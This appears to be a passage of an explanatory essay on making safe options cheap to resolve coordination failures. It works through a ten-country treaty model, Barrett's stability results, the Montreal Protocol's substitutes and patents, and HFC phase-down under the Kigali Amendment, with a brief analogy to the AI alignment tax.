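# Making the safe option cheap as a way around coordination failure: ozone, solar power and AI

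## How could a cheaper safe option end a coordination failure?

In a coordination failure, everyone is worse off than they could be if they acted together, but nobody gains by changing course alone, so the situation persists. Pollution that crosses borders is the standard example. All countries would be better off if all of them cleaned up, yet a country that cleans up pays the full cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Economists call such a benefit a public good because nobody can exclude others from it. A country that benefits from others' restraint or spending without contributing is free riding.

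Governments usually try to escape these failures by agreement. The other route is to make the safe option cheap. The safe option is any product or practice that avoids the shared harm, such as a refrigerant that doesn't damage the ozone layer, a solar panel in place of a coal plant, or perhaps an AI system that reliably does what its developers intend. If it costs little enough, countries and firms may adopt it for their own reasons, leaving little to negotiate. It takes some arithmetic to work out how low the cost must be and whether it has to fall before the agreement or can fall afterward.

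### Ten countries and one pollutant

Suppose ten countries share an atmosphere. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of c, or carry on as before. Each cut brings a benefit of 2 to each of the ten countries, so the country that pays for it receives 2 of the total benefit of 20.

A country that considers only its own gains and losses compares c with 2, its benefit from its own cut. If c is 1, it cuts, whatever the others do. If c is 11, cutting leaves it 9 worse off than not cutting, whether none of the others cut or all nine do. So no country cuts and each gets nothing, although if all ten had cut, each would have received 20, paid 11 and come out 9 ahead. The same failure occurs at any cost between 2 and 20. Above 20, there is no coordination failure because a cut costs more than it is worth to the whole group.

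When c is 25, it is sensible to live with the pollution. When c falls to 19, joint action becomes worthwhile, and each country would gain 1 from it. As c falls further, the joint gain grows and each country's loss from acting alone shrinks, but no country acts while that loss remains. At a cost of 3, the ten countries together forgo a gain of 170 because each would lose 1 by acting alone.

When c is below 2, every government wants the cut for its own country's sake. It may still have to legislate, because the firm or household that pays c receives only a small fraction of the national benefit. When c is below zero, the clean product is cheaper than the dirty one, so even a buyer who cares nothing about pollution will choose it. In AI, the equivalent of c is the alignment tax, the extra cost in money, time or performance of an aligned AI system over an equally capable unaligned one.

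### What a treaty can add

Countries stuck between 2 and 20 can try to sign a treaty. No world government can make them join or stay, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep it. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) restates the two conditions economists use to test for this. A treaty is internally stable if no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining.

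In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found with two models that such treaties attract many members mainly when they add little to what the members would have done anyway. The reasoning is easiest to follow in his simpler model from *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), which has the ten-country example as a special case. Members decide jointly, and they cut as long as the group gains from it. With k members, each receives 2k and pays c, so they cut whenever k is larger than c/2. The stable treaty has the smallest whole number of members that satisfies this condition.

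To see why, suppose the cost is 3 and all ten have signed. Each nets 17. If one leaves, the other nine keep cutting because they still net 15 each, and the leaver gets 18 without cutting. A member therefore gains 1 by leaving, and the same is true at every size down to three members. With two members, each nets 1. If one leaves, the other stops cutting too, because it would bear a cost of 3 for a benefit of 2. Two is the only size at which a departure ends the treaty, and that prospect keeps both members in.

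At a cost of 19, the same logic keeps all ten countries in the treaty. If one left, the other nine would each be paying 19 for a benefit of 18, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its gain of 1. With all ten taking part, the total gain is 10.

| Cost of a cut (c) | Countries that cut with no treaty | Members of the stable treaty | Total net gain with the treaty | Total net gain if all ten cut |
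|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 50 |
| 11 | 0 | 6 | 54 | 90 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 52 | 130 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 34 | 170 |
| 1 | 10 | none needed | 190 | 190 |
| −1 | 10 | none needed | 210 | 210 |

The third column shows that while the deadlock lasts, the treaty shrinks as the safe option gets cheaper, because a smaller group now finds it worthwhile to carry on without a defector. Once the option's cost falls to 2, everyone cuts.

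Barrett argues that countries would not want to carry out a threat to stop cutting if one of them cheats, though he accepts that such a threat works in theory when countries meet year after year. Suppose cutting costs each country 3, and one country has cheated and must make amends by cutting alone for a period while the other nine hold back. Each of the nine gets 2 in that period, but would get 17 if they forgave the cheat and all ten resumed cutting. The cheat therefore knows they would forgive it. In this example the threat is believable only if the cost of cutting, c, is at least 18, which is again the range where cooperation is hardly worth having.

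The shrinking membership seems partly an artefact of the all-or-nothing choice. In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, Barrett let ten countries choose how much to cut, with costs that rise as the square of the amount. The stable treaty then has three members whatever the cost of cutting. It raises the group's total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Halving the cost in this version doubles what every country cuts, inside the treaty and out. That is a real improvement and a much less perverse result than a shrinking treaty, although it still brings in no new members.

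Both versions also assume identical countries. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* reports a 2013 model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which countries differ. Large treaties can be stable in that model, but only if their members contribute little to the common good. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, argue that the consensus that stable treaties are small, except perhaps where little is at stake, rests on examples with particular formulas. Without those formulas, they find conditions under which a stable treaty can be large even when the potential benefits are large too. So Barrett's result is a serious warning about a common kind of case, but it doesn't rule out large treaties that do a lot of good. The FAO report acknowledges that the models are rather special, but holds that the incentive to free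 ride that they describe is real.

### Three claims about cheapness

"Cheap technology made cooperation possible" can mean at least three things, and they call for different policies.

A cheaper safe option can end a coordination failure by becoming cheap enough for each country to adopt alone. In the example, this happens when c falls below 2 or, in the strictest form, below zero. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* describes the strict form for climate policy, in which clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, so all countries want it and there is no burden left to share. A treaty signed under these conditions may have nearly universal membership and perfect compliance and still have changed very little. We can check by looking at what countries did before they signed and what countries outside the treaty did.

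It can also mean that the safe option became cheap enough for countries to sign a treaty. Here c stays above 2, so no country cuts alone and a treaty is still needed. The simple model seems to leave little room for this, but it leaves out penalties that real treaties can use. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and this costs each outsider 5. Staying out now saves a country c but loses it 7, which is the penalty of 5 plus the benefit of 2 from its own cut, so it joins whenever c is below 7. If c falls from 11 to 6, a country still won't cut on its own, but it will now join the treaty. This depends on members being willing to impose the penalty, which hurts them too, and Barrett says only that trade sanctions *may* succeed where a threat to resume polluting fails.

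In the third meaning, the treaty comes before the fall in cost. The safe option is still expensive when the parties sign, and they sign because they expect the treaty to make it cheap by creating a market that firms invest in serving. Suppose a cut costs each country 10 if fewer than five countries are buying the equipment, and 1 if five or more are. No country will go first, because it would pay 10 for a benefit of 2. But if five commit together, each pays only 1 and has no wish to leave, and the other five then join without pressure. The countries need confidence that enough others will move, since free riding is no longer the obstacle, and a treaty can provide that confidence even without penalties.

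This works only if the cost falls far enough to make cutting the better choice for a country on its own. Barrett also considers cooperation that becomes cheaper as more countries take part, but he assumes the cost falls too little for that, so the free-rider problem remains. In the example, if the cost fell from 10 to 3, the countries would still face a milder form of the same deadlock.

In hindsight the three are hard to tell apart, because each involves a cheap substitute and a long list of signatories. They can also occur together. Barrett argued both that industrial countries would have banned ozone-depleting chemicals unilaterally and that the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol were what deterred free riders. The difference matters for policy. If the substitute has to be cheap first, governments should pay for research and delay the treaty until the substitute is affordable. If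 the treaty is what brings the cost down, delaying it is a mistake, because the substitute will stay expensive without it.

### The technological fix

The general idea is older than the treaty models. Alvin Weinberg (1966), who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* how far engineers could get around social problems without first changing how people think. In his account, a social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that harms the rest, and persuading them one by one is slow and usually disappointing. A "technological fix" reduces the harm without changing their motives, for example by building cars in which people who drive drunk survive a crash.

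Some of his examples amount to a lower c. He preferred the intra-uterine device to the contraceptive pill because a woman has to decide on it once instead of every day. Other examples depended on a c that nobody had yet observed. He thought desalination would end quarrels over water because taking water from the sea deprives no one else of a share. But the plan needed extremely cheap energy from very large nuclear reactors, which was still a forecast in 1966.

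He also pointed out that a technical problem takes far fewer decisions than a social one. Once Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, organising the work was comparatively simple. The ten-country example supports this, within limits. If c is 11 and research could bring it down to 1 for everybody, each country's gain would rise from 0 to 19. So if the research costs less than 19, one country will pay for it out of self-interest, and the deadlock will end without the others having to agree to anything. If it costs between 19 and 190, it is still worth doing for the group, but no country will fund it alone, so the free-rider problem now applies to paying for research instead of cutting pollution.

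Weinberg did not think technological fixes were enough. He called them "incomplete and metastable" and said they tend to replace one social problem with another. His main illustration was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with a partial and very fragile peace. He agreed with his critics that putting a fix into effect also takes social action, and that technology would never replace social engineering. He expected technology to provide wider options and more time.

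In a 2008 *Nature* article, "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to predict which problems a technological fix can solve. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their argument, which rests on comparing vaccination with teaching children to read. Both have attracted a great deal of research, but only vaccination has made steady progress.

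Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the link between cause and effect. A vaccine contains most of what is needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system, whereas a reading method depends on the teacher, the school and the child. The second is that people must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. The effectiveness of vaccines is hard to dispute, although they have always had opponents, so doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can coordinate without much negotiation. The third is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccination had such a core two centuries ago, drawn from trial and error and folk wisdom, long before anyone could explain why it worked.

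Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the rules as a procedure for screening technologies within a wider process of choice, which seems right, since the rules come from a contrast between two cases. The rules also bring out an assumption in the ten-country example, that everybody knows what a cut is, can see whether a country has made one, and agrees that it brings a benefit of 2. Where the second rule fails, buyers cannot tell the safe product from one that only looks safe, so a low price does not show that the safe option has become cheap. The third rule matters most to governments thinking of signing before the substitute is cheap. If the technology already has a working core to improve, they have some basis for expecting the cost to fall. If it does not, Sarewitz and Nelson advise describing the research as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, which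 is a poor basis for a treaty.

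## Did substitutes make the Montreal Protocol possible, or did the Protocol produce the substitutes?

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries stopped making most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty is the usual example of countries overcoming a global coordination failure, but people disagree about whether chemical companies already had affordable substitutes when governments signed it in 1987, or developed them later because of it. The answer depends on the order of events and the price of the substitutes at each stage.

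### From the first warning to the full phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so a loss of ozone leads to more skin cancer.

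The United States then accounted for nearly half of world CFC use. DuPont, the largest producer, owned more than half of American production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company funded research into the theory and lobbied for delay, while promising to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. American consumers didn't wait for that evidence and quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Johnson Wax dropped CFC propellants in 1975, other consumer companies followed, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the propellants in all but essential uses.

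Canada, Sweden and a few other countries passed similar bans. No treaty required them, but they cost very little because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), who worked on the phase-out, recall in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that other propellants were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch. In the terms of the ten-country example, c for a spray can was about zero or negative.

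CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, air conditioning and solvents than in aerosols. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the work around 1981. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Political pressure had also eased. The National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. Industry had blocked a 1980 EPA proposal to extend controls beyond aerosols, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in reviving it.

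In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted it, and nobody could yet prove that CFCs were the cause. Meanwhile, growing CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the sales lost when Americans stopped buying CFC aerosols. In mid-1986 two DuPont scientists modelled the effects of continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs.

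Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial interest strongly influenced this decision. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many plants, and CFC prices had stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Officials at DuPont and at the industry's lobbying group also expected that if they did nothing, American regulation would be strict while European competitors remained free to carry on. The substitutes would be speciality chemicals with higher profit margins, because they were difficult to make and few companies could do it.

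The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two CFCs they were mainly meant to replace. No customer would pay that while CFCs remained on sale, so governments had to create the market. Once they had, customers had little reason to resist, because the chemical made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner.

Other estimates of the price gap are lower but support the same conclusion. Manufacturers who gave up their research around 1981 had estimated that substitutes would cost 2 to 5 times as much as CFCs. In 1987, when CFCs cost between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram, a team of international experts working for the EPA put the figure at 3 to 5 times. The two estimates may have counted different things, but they don't suggest that substitutes had become cheaper in the years before the treaty.

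On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere and confirmed the link between chlorine and the Antarctic ozone hole. Within a week, DuPont's management had decided to stop making CFCs.

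The treaty's members agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. President George Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. In Copenhagen in 1992, the members extended the controls to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were CFC substitutes but still did some damage to ozone. Within a decade of the treaty's signing, world production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

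### Did the research come before or after 1987?

The economist Eugenie Dugoua made the first quantitative study of whether the treaty caused the research, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). It began with 14 molecules that scientists and industry experts had named as the best candidates to replace CFCs. All were HCFCs or hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which resemble CFCs but have hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine. Chemists had known about such compounds for decades, and some of the first patents date from the 1930s. The remaining work was to find out whether they were safe, produce them cheaply in large quantities, and adapt equipment to them.

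Dugoua searched the text of American patents and Elsevier journal articles for any of these molecules' names. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Both counts were low and flat before 1987 and climbed steeply afterwards. The increase alone proves little, because chemical research of every kind may have been growing.

She therefore needed a comparison group, and chose chemicals that American law classes as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. Like the CFC substitutes, they have many industrial uses, but they have nothing to do with ozone. She removed three that firms had proposed as CFC substitutes and any that appeared far more often than the substitutes did. She then kept the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes.

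Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group's count after 1987 from the change in the substitutes' count. The result measures the treaty's effect if the two counts would have moved in parallel without it. New American rules on the air pollutants could have violated that assumption, so she ended the comparison in 1992 for patents and in 1995 for articles, which take longer to appear.

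Before 1987, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year. Afterwards, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. For articles, the increase was about 13 a year from a base of 2.2, or more than 500%. The effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, a delay of two to three years, which is about how long new research would be expected to take.

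These percentages probably overstate the effect. About 40% of the patents name more than one of the molecules, so adding up the figures for each molecule counts those patents more than once. Dugoua's second method avoids this by treating all 14 molecules as one unit and counting each patent once. It compares them with a synthetic control, a weighted average of air pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985.

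| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase in patents | Extra articles a year | Increase in articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per molecule | about 400% | 13 per molecule | more than 500% |
| Synthetic control | 84 for all 14 together | about 135% | 49 for all 14 together | about 180% |

The synthetic-control figures seem safer to quote, and even by those, patenting more than doubled. All these numbers come from the working paper of 18 June 2023. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the study three days later and published it in 2025 as *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*. The published abstract draws the same conclusion but gives no estimates.

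Another possible explanation for the increase is that firms made the breakthrough before 1987 and kept it secret until the treaty made it valuable. European governments and companies suspected this at the time, and wondered whether American support for controls meant that DuPont had a substitute ready.

Dugoua tested this by working out what a firm with a hidden invention would have done once the treaty was signed. Firms in this industry rely on patents more than on secrecy because rivals can often work out how a chemical is made, and several companies were working on the same molecules. Any firm with a finished invention should therefore have patented it quickly in the autumn of 1987, and patents should have jumped within months. Instead, monthly patent counts rose gradually. The pattern was broadly similar for firms that had patented substitutes before 1987 and those that hadn't. Of the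 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents.

DuPont did have a head start. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute, as early as 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the Protocol was signed. Dugoua also finds that DuPont and its competitor Allied filed several influential patents in the first few weeks after the signing. But the 1980 patent was public and a long way from a usable product. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

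She also considered whether public alarm about the ozone hole could have driven the research. Six of the 14 molecules went into industrial uses that consumers never see, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all six also rose sharply, so consumer pressure is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of everything else governments did after 1987. As Dugoua says, her estimate covers the signing, the ratifications, the London and Copenhagen amendments and the national laws that put them into effect. The scientific findings of March 1988 also fall within the period, and they would have brought pressure for tighter rules with or without a treaty. Her results are good evidence that firms did most of the research after they began to expect binding limits on CFCs, but weaker evidence that those limits had to come from a treaty.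 The results also measure research activity, so they do not show how far the price of the substitutes fell.

### Four explanations for the treaty's success

Sunstein says American industry changed its position in 1986 apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. Dugoua says the economist Geoffrey Heal and others hold that substitutes were already available or that industry had made a breakthrough. Much of this is true of the 1987 target. In 1987, hairsprays, deodorants and similar aerosols still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer. Americans had replaced theirs a decade earlier, and if other countries had done the same, that would have achieved most of a 50% cut.

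Using CFCs more efficiently and recycling them offered further savings. The EPA's experts thought recovering and reusing refrigerant would cost less than switching to the new chemicals, and could start sooner. Makers of foam food packaging could switch to HCFC-22, which was already produced on a large scale.

The explanation is much weaker for a complete ban. Dugoua describes the costs as firms saw them in 1987 as a curve that starts low and flat, then becomes steeper and more uncertain. Refrigeration and air conditioning were on the steep part. The United States had also made its cheapest cuts in the 1970s, so it had to look for more of its remaining cuts there than Europe did.

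Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed the treaty drove the research. He wrote that it moved industry in directions "that two years earlier had been considered impossible". Dugoua notes that Benedick's only evidence for this was press reports, and her own figures support the claim better.

The electronics industry's experience also supports him, although her data on 14 molecules do not cover it. In January 1988, four months after the Protocol was signed, the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based method of cleaning circuit boards that worked as well as CFC-113, the solvent then in use. Other electronics firms adopted similar methods or found ways to solder without cleaning at all. DuPont had expected to sell these firms a replacement chemical, but instead lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. An environmental manager at one large firm told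 Maxwell and Briscoe that a ban was plainly coming and his company preferred to move at its own pace.

Carmakers went further and jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a before it had full regulatory approval or was in commercial production. Andersen and colleagues say this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest well before the treaty would have required it.

The same authors estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting substances had switched to HFCs and related chemicals. In the other 85%, users had turned to different technologies, prevented leaks, or done without. Some of these alternatives, like the pump spray, existed long before the treaty, which weakens Dugoua's argument. But others, like the new methods in electronics, were innovations that her count of patents would largely miss, so the treaty may have prompted more innovation than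 she measured.

Dugoua explains how a modest treaty could lead to a complete ban by changing one assumption in Barrett's 1994 model, which holds the cost of cutting pollution fixed. She lets the cost of the next cut fall as countries carry out the previous one. In the ten-country example, suppose half of each country's pollution costs 1 to remove and the other half costs 12, and that removing either half brings every country a benefit of 2. Each country would remove the cheap half on its own, but a binding treaty requiring it would still lead firms to start working on alternatives, which might lower the cost of the second half from 12 to 6. At that cost, the trade penalty in the earlier example is enough to make countries join, so a complete ban becomes possible.

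This is roughly what happened between Montreal in 1987 and London in 1990. It also fits the later decisions of the United States and the European Union to phase out CFCs faster than the treaty required, which suggest that the cost had by then fallen below what each stood to gain by acting alone. So the substitutes that existed in 1987 were probably enough for the Montreal treaty, but they were not enough for the ban agreed in 1990. Governments could agree to that ban partly because the first treaty had set firms to work on substitutes.

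A treaty has this effect only if firms believe it will hold, and the trade restrictions gave them reason to. The Protocol restricted trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contained them, and it threatened to ban trade in products made using them. A country that stayed out would find it hard to buy CFCs from members or to sell them refrigerators containing CFCs. It would also have few other trading partners, because nearly all the producing countries had signed.

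Exports mattered a great deal in some developing countries. In Thailand, electronics companies found that 80 or 90% of these solvents went into goods that multinationals made for export. Barrett credits the trade measures with deterring free riders, and Dugoua, citing a 2016 paper by Wagner, says they also brought about almost universal membership. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

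The trade restrictions also mattered to the firms doing the research. DuPont warned that without the broadest possible participation, CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a more expensive product needs to know that nobody will undercut it with the old one. The restrictions therefore help explain how the treaty produced the substitutes. It is hard to say how much they achieved on their own, because from 1990 developing countries could also get money for joining.

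Sunstein argues that the United States pushed so hard for a treaty because it stood to gain from making the Protocol's cuts even if no other country did. During the negotiations, the EPA and the President's Council of Economic Advisers both concluded that ozone depletion would cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165. The Council found that the monetary value of preventing those deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, whether it used the EPA's cost estimate or the industry's. For the United States, then, c was already below the benefit of its own cut, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

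The finding depends on the value given to preventing deaths far in the future. Sunstein acknowledges that the analysis used a relatively low discount rate, which makes distant benefits count for more. He also says the Council's study settled the dispute within the administration. Dugoua, following Benedick, gives more weight to Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed and who unexpectedly overruled his own officials. The favourable study and Reagan's support may both have been necessary.

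US policy before 1987 fits Sunstein's account only in part. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols, where the ban cost little, and then imposed no comparable controls on refrigerants or solvents for almost a decade. This may simply be because the full benefits were not yet known. A gain for the country as a whole may also not have been enough to overcome opposition from the firms that would pay for the controls, at least until those firms changed their minds.

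If Sunstein is right, it is harder to credit the treaty with the effects Dugoua estimates. An American ban alone would also have created a market for substitutes, so some of the patents would have been filed without the treaty. But American self-interest does not explain why European governments joined after several of them had resisted controls for years, still less why developing countries did.

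### The Multilateral Fund and access to patented substitutes

In 1990 industrial countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but use in developing countries was growing fast. Their governments argued that they had not caused the problem and should not have to pay to fix it. If developing countries had stayed out of the Protocol, their growing production could have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

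The industrial countries agreed at the London meeting to set up the Multilateral Fund. It pays the agreed incremental costs of the transition, meaning what a country spends to give up the old chemicals beyond what it would have spent anyway. Developing countries qualify if they use less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. In the ten-country example, some countries would pay part of c for others, so that joining becomes worthwhile for governments with less money or less to gain from protecting the ozone layer. Donors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

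By December 2014 the fund had spent about $3.2 billion, according to *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (2014), published by the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development (IGSD), an environmental policy group. IGSD credits the fund's projects with cutting about 459,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. That works out at about $7 a kilogram, several times the price of the CFCs themselves, but the $3.2 billion total was a small sum for most of the world's governments to raise together over more than two decades.

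Access to the technology caused more trouble. A handful of large companies in industrial countries owned most of the know-how, and each planned to specialise in particular compounds, which would limit competition. Developing countries wanted a guarantee that their own producers could make the substitutes. In the London agreement, governments promised to make access easier but did not specify how, and they rejected any requirement that companies license their technology. Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers, especially those in developing countries, as the main losers from the treaty.

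DuPont had supported controls because it expected high prices and few competitors, but the same conditions made substitutes hard for poorer countries to obtain. The US Congress recovered some of the industry's gains with a windfall tax on CFCs, whose price was likely to rise as supply shrank, but the tax did not help factories abroad that could not get a licence.

Twenty-five years later, when the treaty's members discussed replacing HFCs in April 2015, they asked again whether patents held by a few companies would keep others out of the market. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American think tank, reports that they were also still asking whether the Multilateral Fund's guidelines allowed it to pay for patents and licences (C2ES 2015).

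## What did the replacement chemicals cost the climate, and what did the Kigali Amendment change?

After the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer, firms developed HCFCs, which do much less damage to ozone, and HFCs, which do none. Both are also strong greenhouse gases, but the treaty did not restrict chemicals for their effect on the climate. By 2009 several governments were proposing to use the same treaty to get rid of HFCs.

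### How much each gas warms

The Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone depletion potential, which is how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The climate equivalent is global warming potential (GWP). It measures how much heat a kilogram of a gas traps relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a fixed period, usually 100 years. A gas has a high GWP if it absorbs a lot of infrared radiation or stays in the air for a long time. HFC-134a has a GWP of 1,430, so a car air conditioner that leaks its whole 0.7-kilogram charge warms the climate about as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

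| Gas | Typical use | Ozone depletion potential | GWP over 100 years | Lifetime in the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators and car air conditioners until the 1990s | 1.0 | 10,900 | about 100 years |
| HCFC-22 | Home air conditioners | 0.055 | 1,810 | about 12 years |
| HFC-134a | Successor to CFC-12 | 0 | 1,430 | about 14 years |
| HFO-1234yf | Successor to HFC-134a in cars | 0 | less than 1 | about 11 days |

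The last gas in the table is a hydrofluoroolefin, or HFO. Its molecule contains a double bond between carbon atoms, which reacts so readily in the lower atmosphere that the gas breaks down before it can trap much heat. For the other three gases, the table gives the GWPs that the Protocol now uses. Later scientific estimates differ from these by up to about 15%. The choice of period changes the GWP more. HFC-134a does most of its warming early, so its GWP over 20 years is 3,830.

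HFC-134a causes about an eighth as much warming per kilogram as CFC-12. But makers of home air conditioners mostly replaced HCFC-22 with R-410A, a blend of two HFCs with a GWP of 2,088. R-410A does not deplete ozone, but it warms the climate slightly more per kilogram than HCFC-22. In household refrigerators, HFCs seem to have been avoidable. In 1993 a German manufacturer, with Greenpeace's backing, began selling models cooled by hydrocarbons, which have very low GWPs and do not deplete ozone. Most new household refrigerators now use a hydrocarbon. Because hydrocarbons are flammable, they suit small sealed appliances better than large systems.

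### Warming avoided and warming added

Governments phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, but doing so also greatly helped the climate. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that the Protocol is on course to avoid 2.5°C of warming by 2100. About 1.7°C of this comes from keeping the gases out of the air. Another 0.85°C comes from protecting plants, which would have stored less carbon under stronger ultraviolet light.

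IGSD campaigns for the treaty, and its 2.5°C figure depends on how much CFC use would have grown without the treaty. Consumer pressure and national bans would probably have restrained that growth, so the figure seems best read as an upper estimate. There is little doubt that CFCs and related gases warmed the planet substantially. Friedel, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reaffirm this for the second half of the twentieth century in *Confirming the substantial contribution of ozone-depleting halocarbon emissions to global warming*.

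Ozone is a greenhouse gas, so the recovery of the ozone layer offsets part of the climate benefit of phasing out CFCs. Earth.com's *ozone recovery will amplify near term global warming* describes a study led by Bill Collins of the University of Reading, which used seven climate and chemistry models. Without strong air pollution controls, ozone in the models adds about 0.27 watts of heating per square metre between 2015 and 2050, more than anything except carbon dioxide. That total includes both the recovery of the ozone layer and the build-up of ozone from pollution nearer the ground, so only part of it results from giving up CFCs.

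Growing use of HFCs threatened to cancel more of the climate benefit of phasing out the older chemicals. *The Kigali Amendment* (UN Environment Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, as HFCs replaced the older chemicals and more people bought air conditioners. At that rate, use doubles every five to seven years, and three doublings would cancel an eightfold improvement in GWP. Without controls, according to the Secretariat, annual HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

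Every four years, scientists assess the state of the ozone layer for the treaty's members. The 2022 assessment, published by NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, estimates that controlling HFCs avoids 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Uncontrolled HFCs would therefore have cancelled roughly a fifth to a third of the 1.7°C direct saving from removing CFCs, described above, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different models. The next assessment will update the HFC trends. Its executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

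### The Kigali Amendment

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the Protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase down HFCs, the first chemicals in the treaty that do not deplete ozone. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat explains that members found legal grounds in the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which also covers changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. Members also had a practical reason to use the Protocol. Substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs, so a treaty that cuts production and consumption on a timetable suited the problem better than the UN's climate agreements, which deal with emissions.

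The amendment divides countries into four groups. Each country's baseline is its average HFC use over three years, in carbon dioxide equivalent, plus a percentage of its existing HCFC baseline. The added percentage allows for the HFCs a country would need to replace HCFCs.

| Group | HFC baseline years | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Later cuts from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
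| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 65% | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 65% | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

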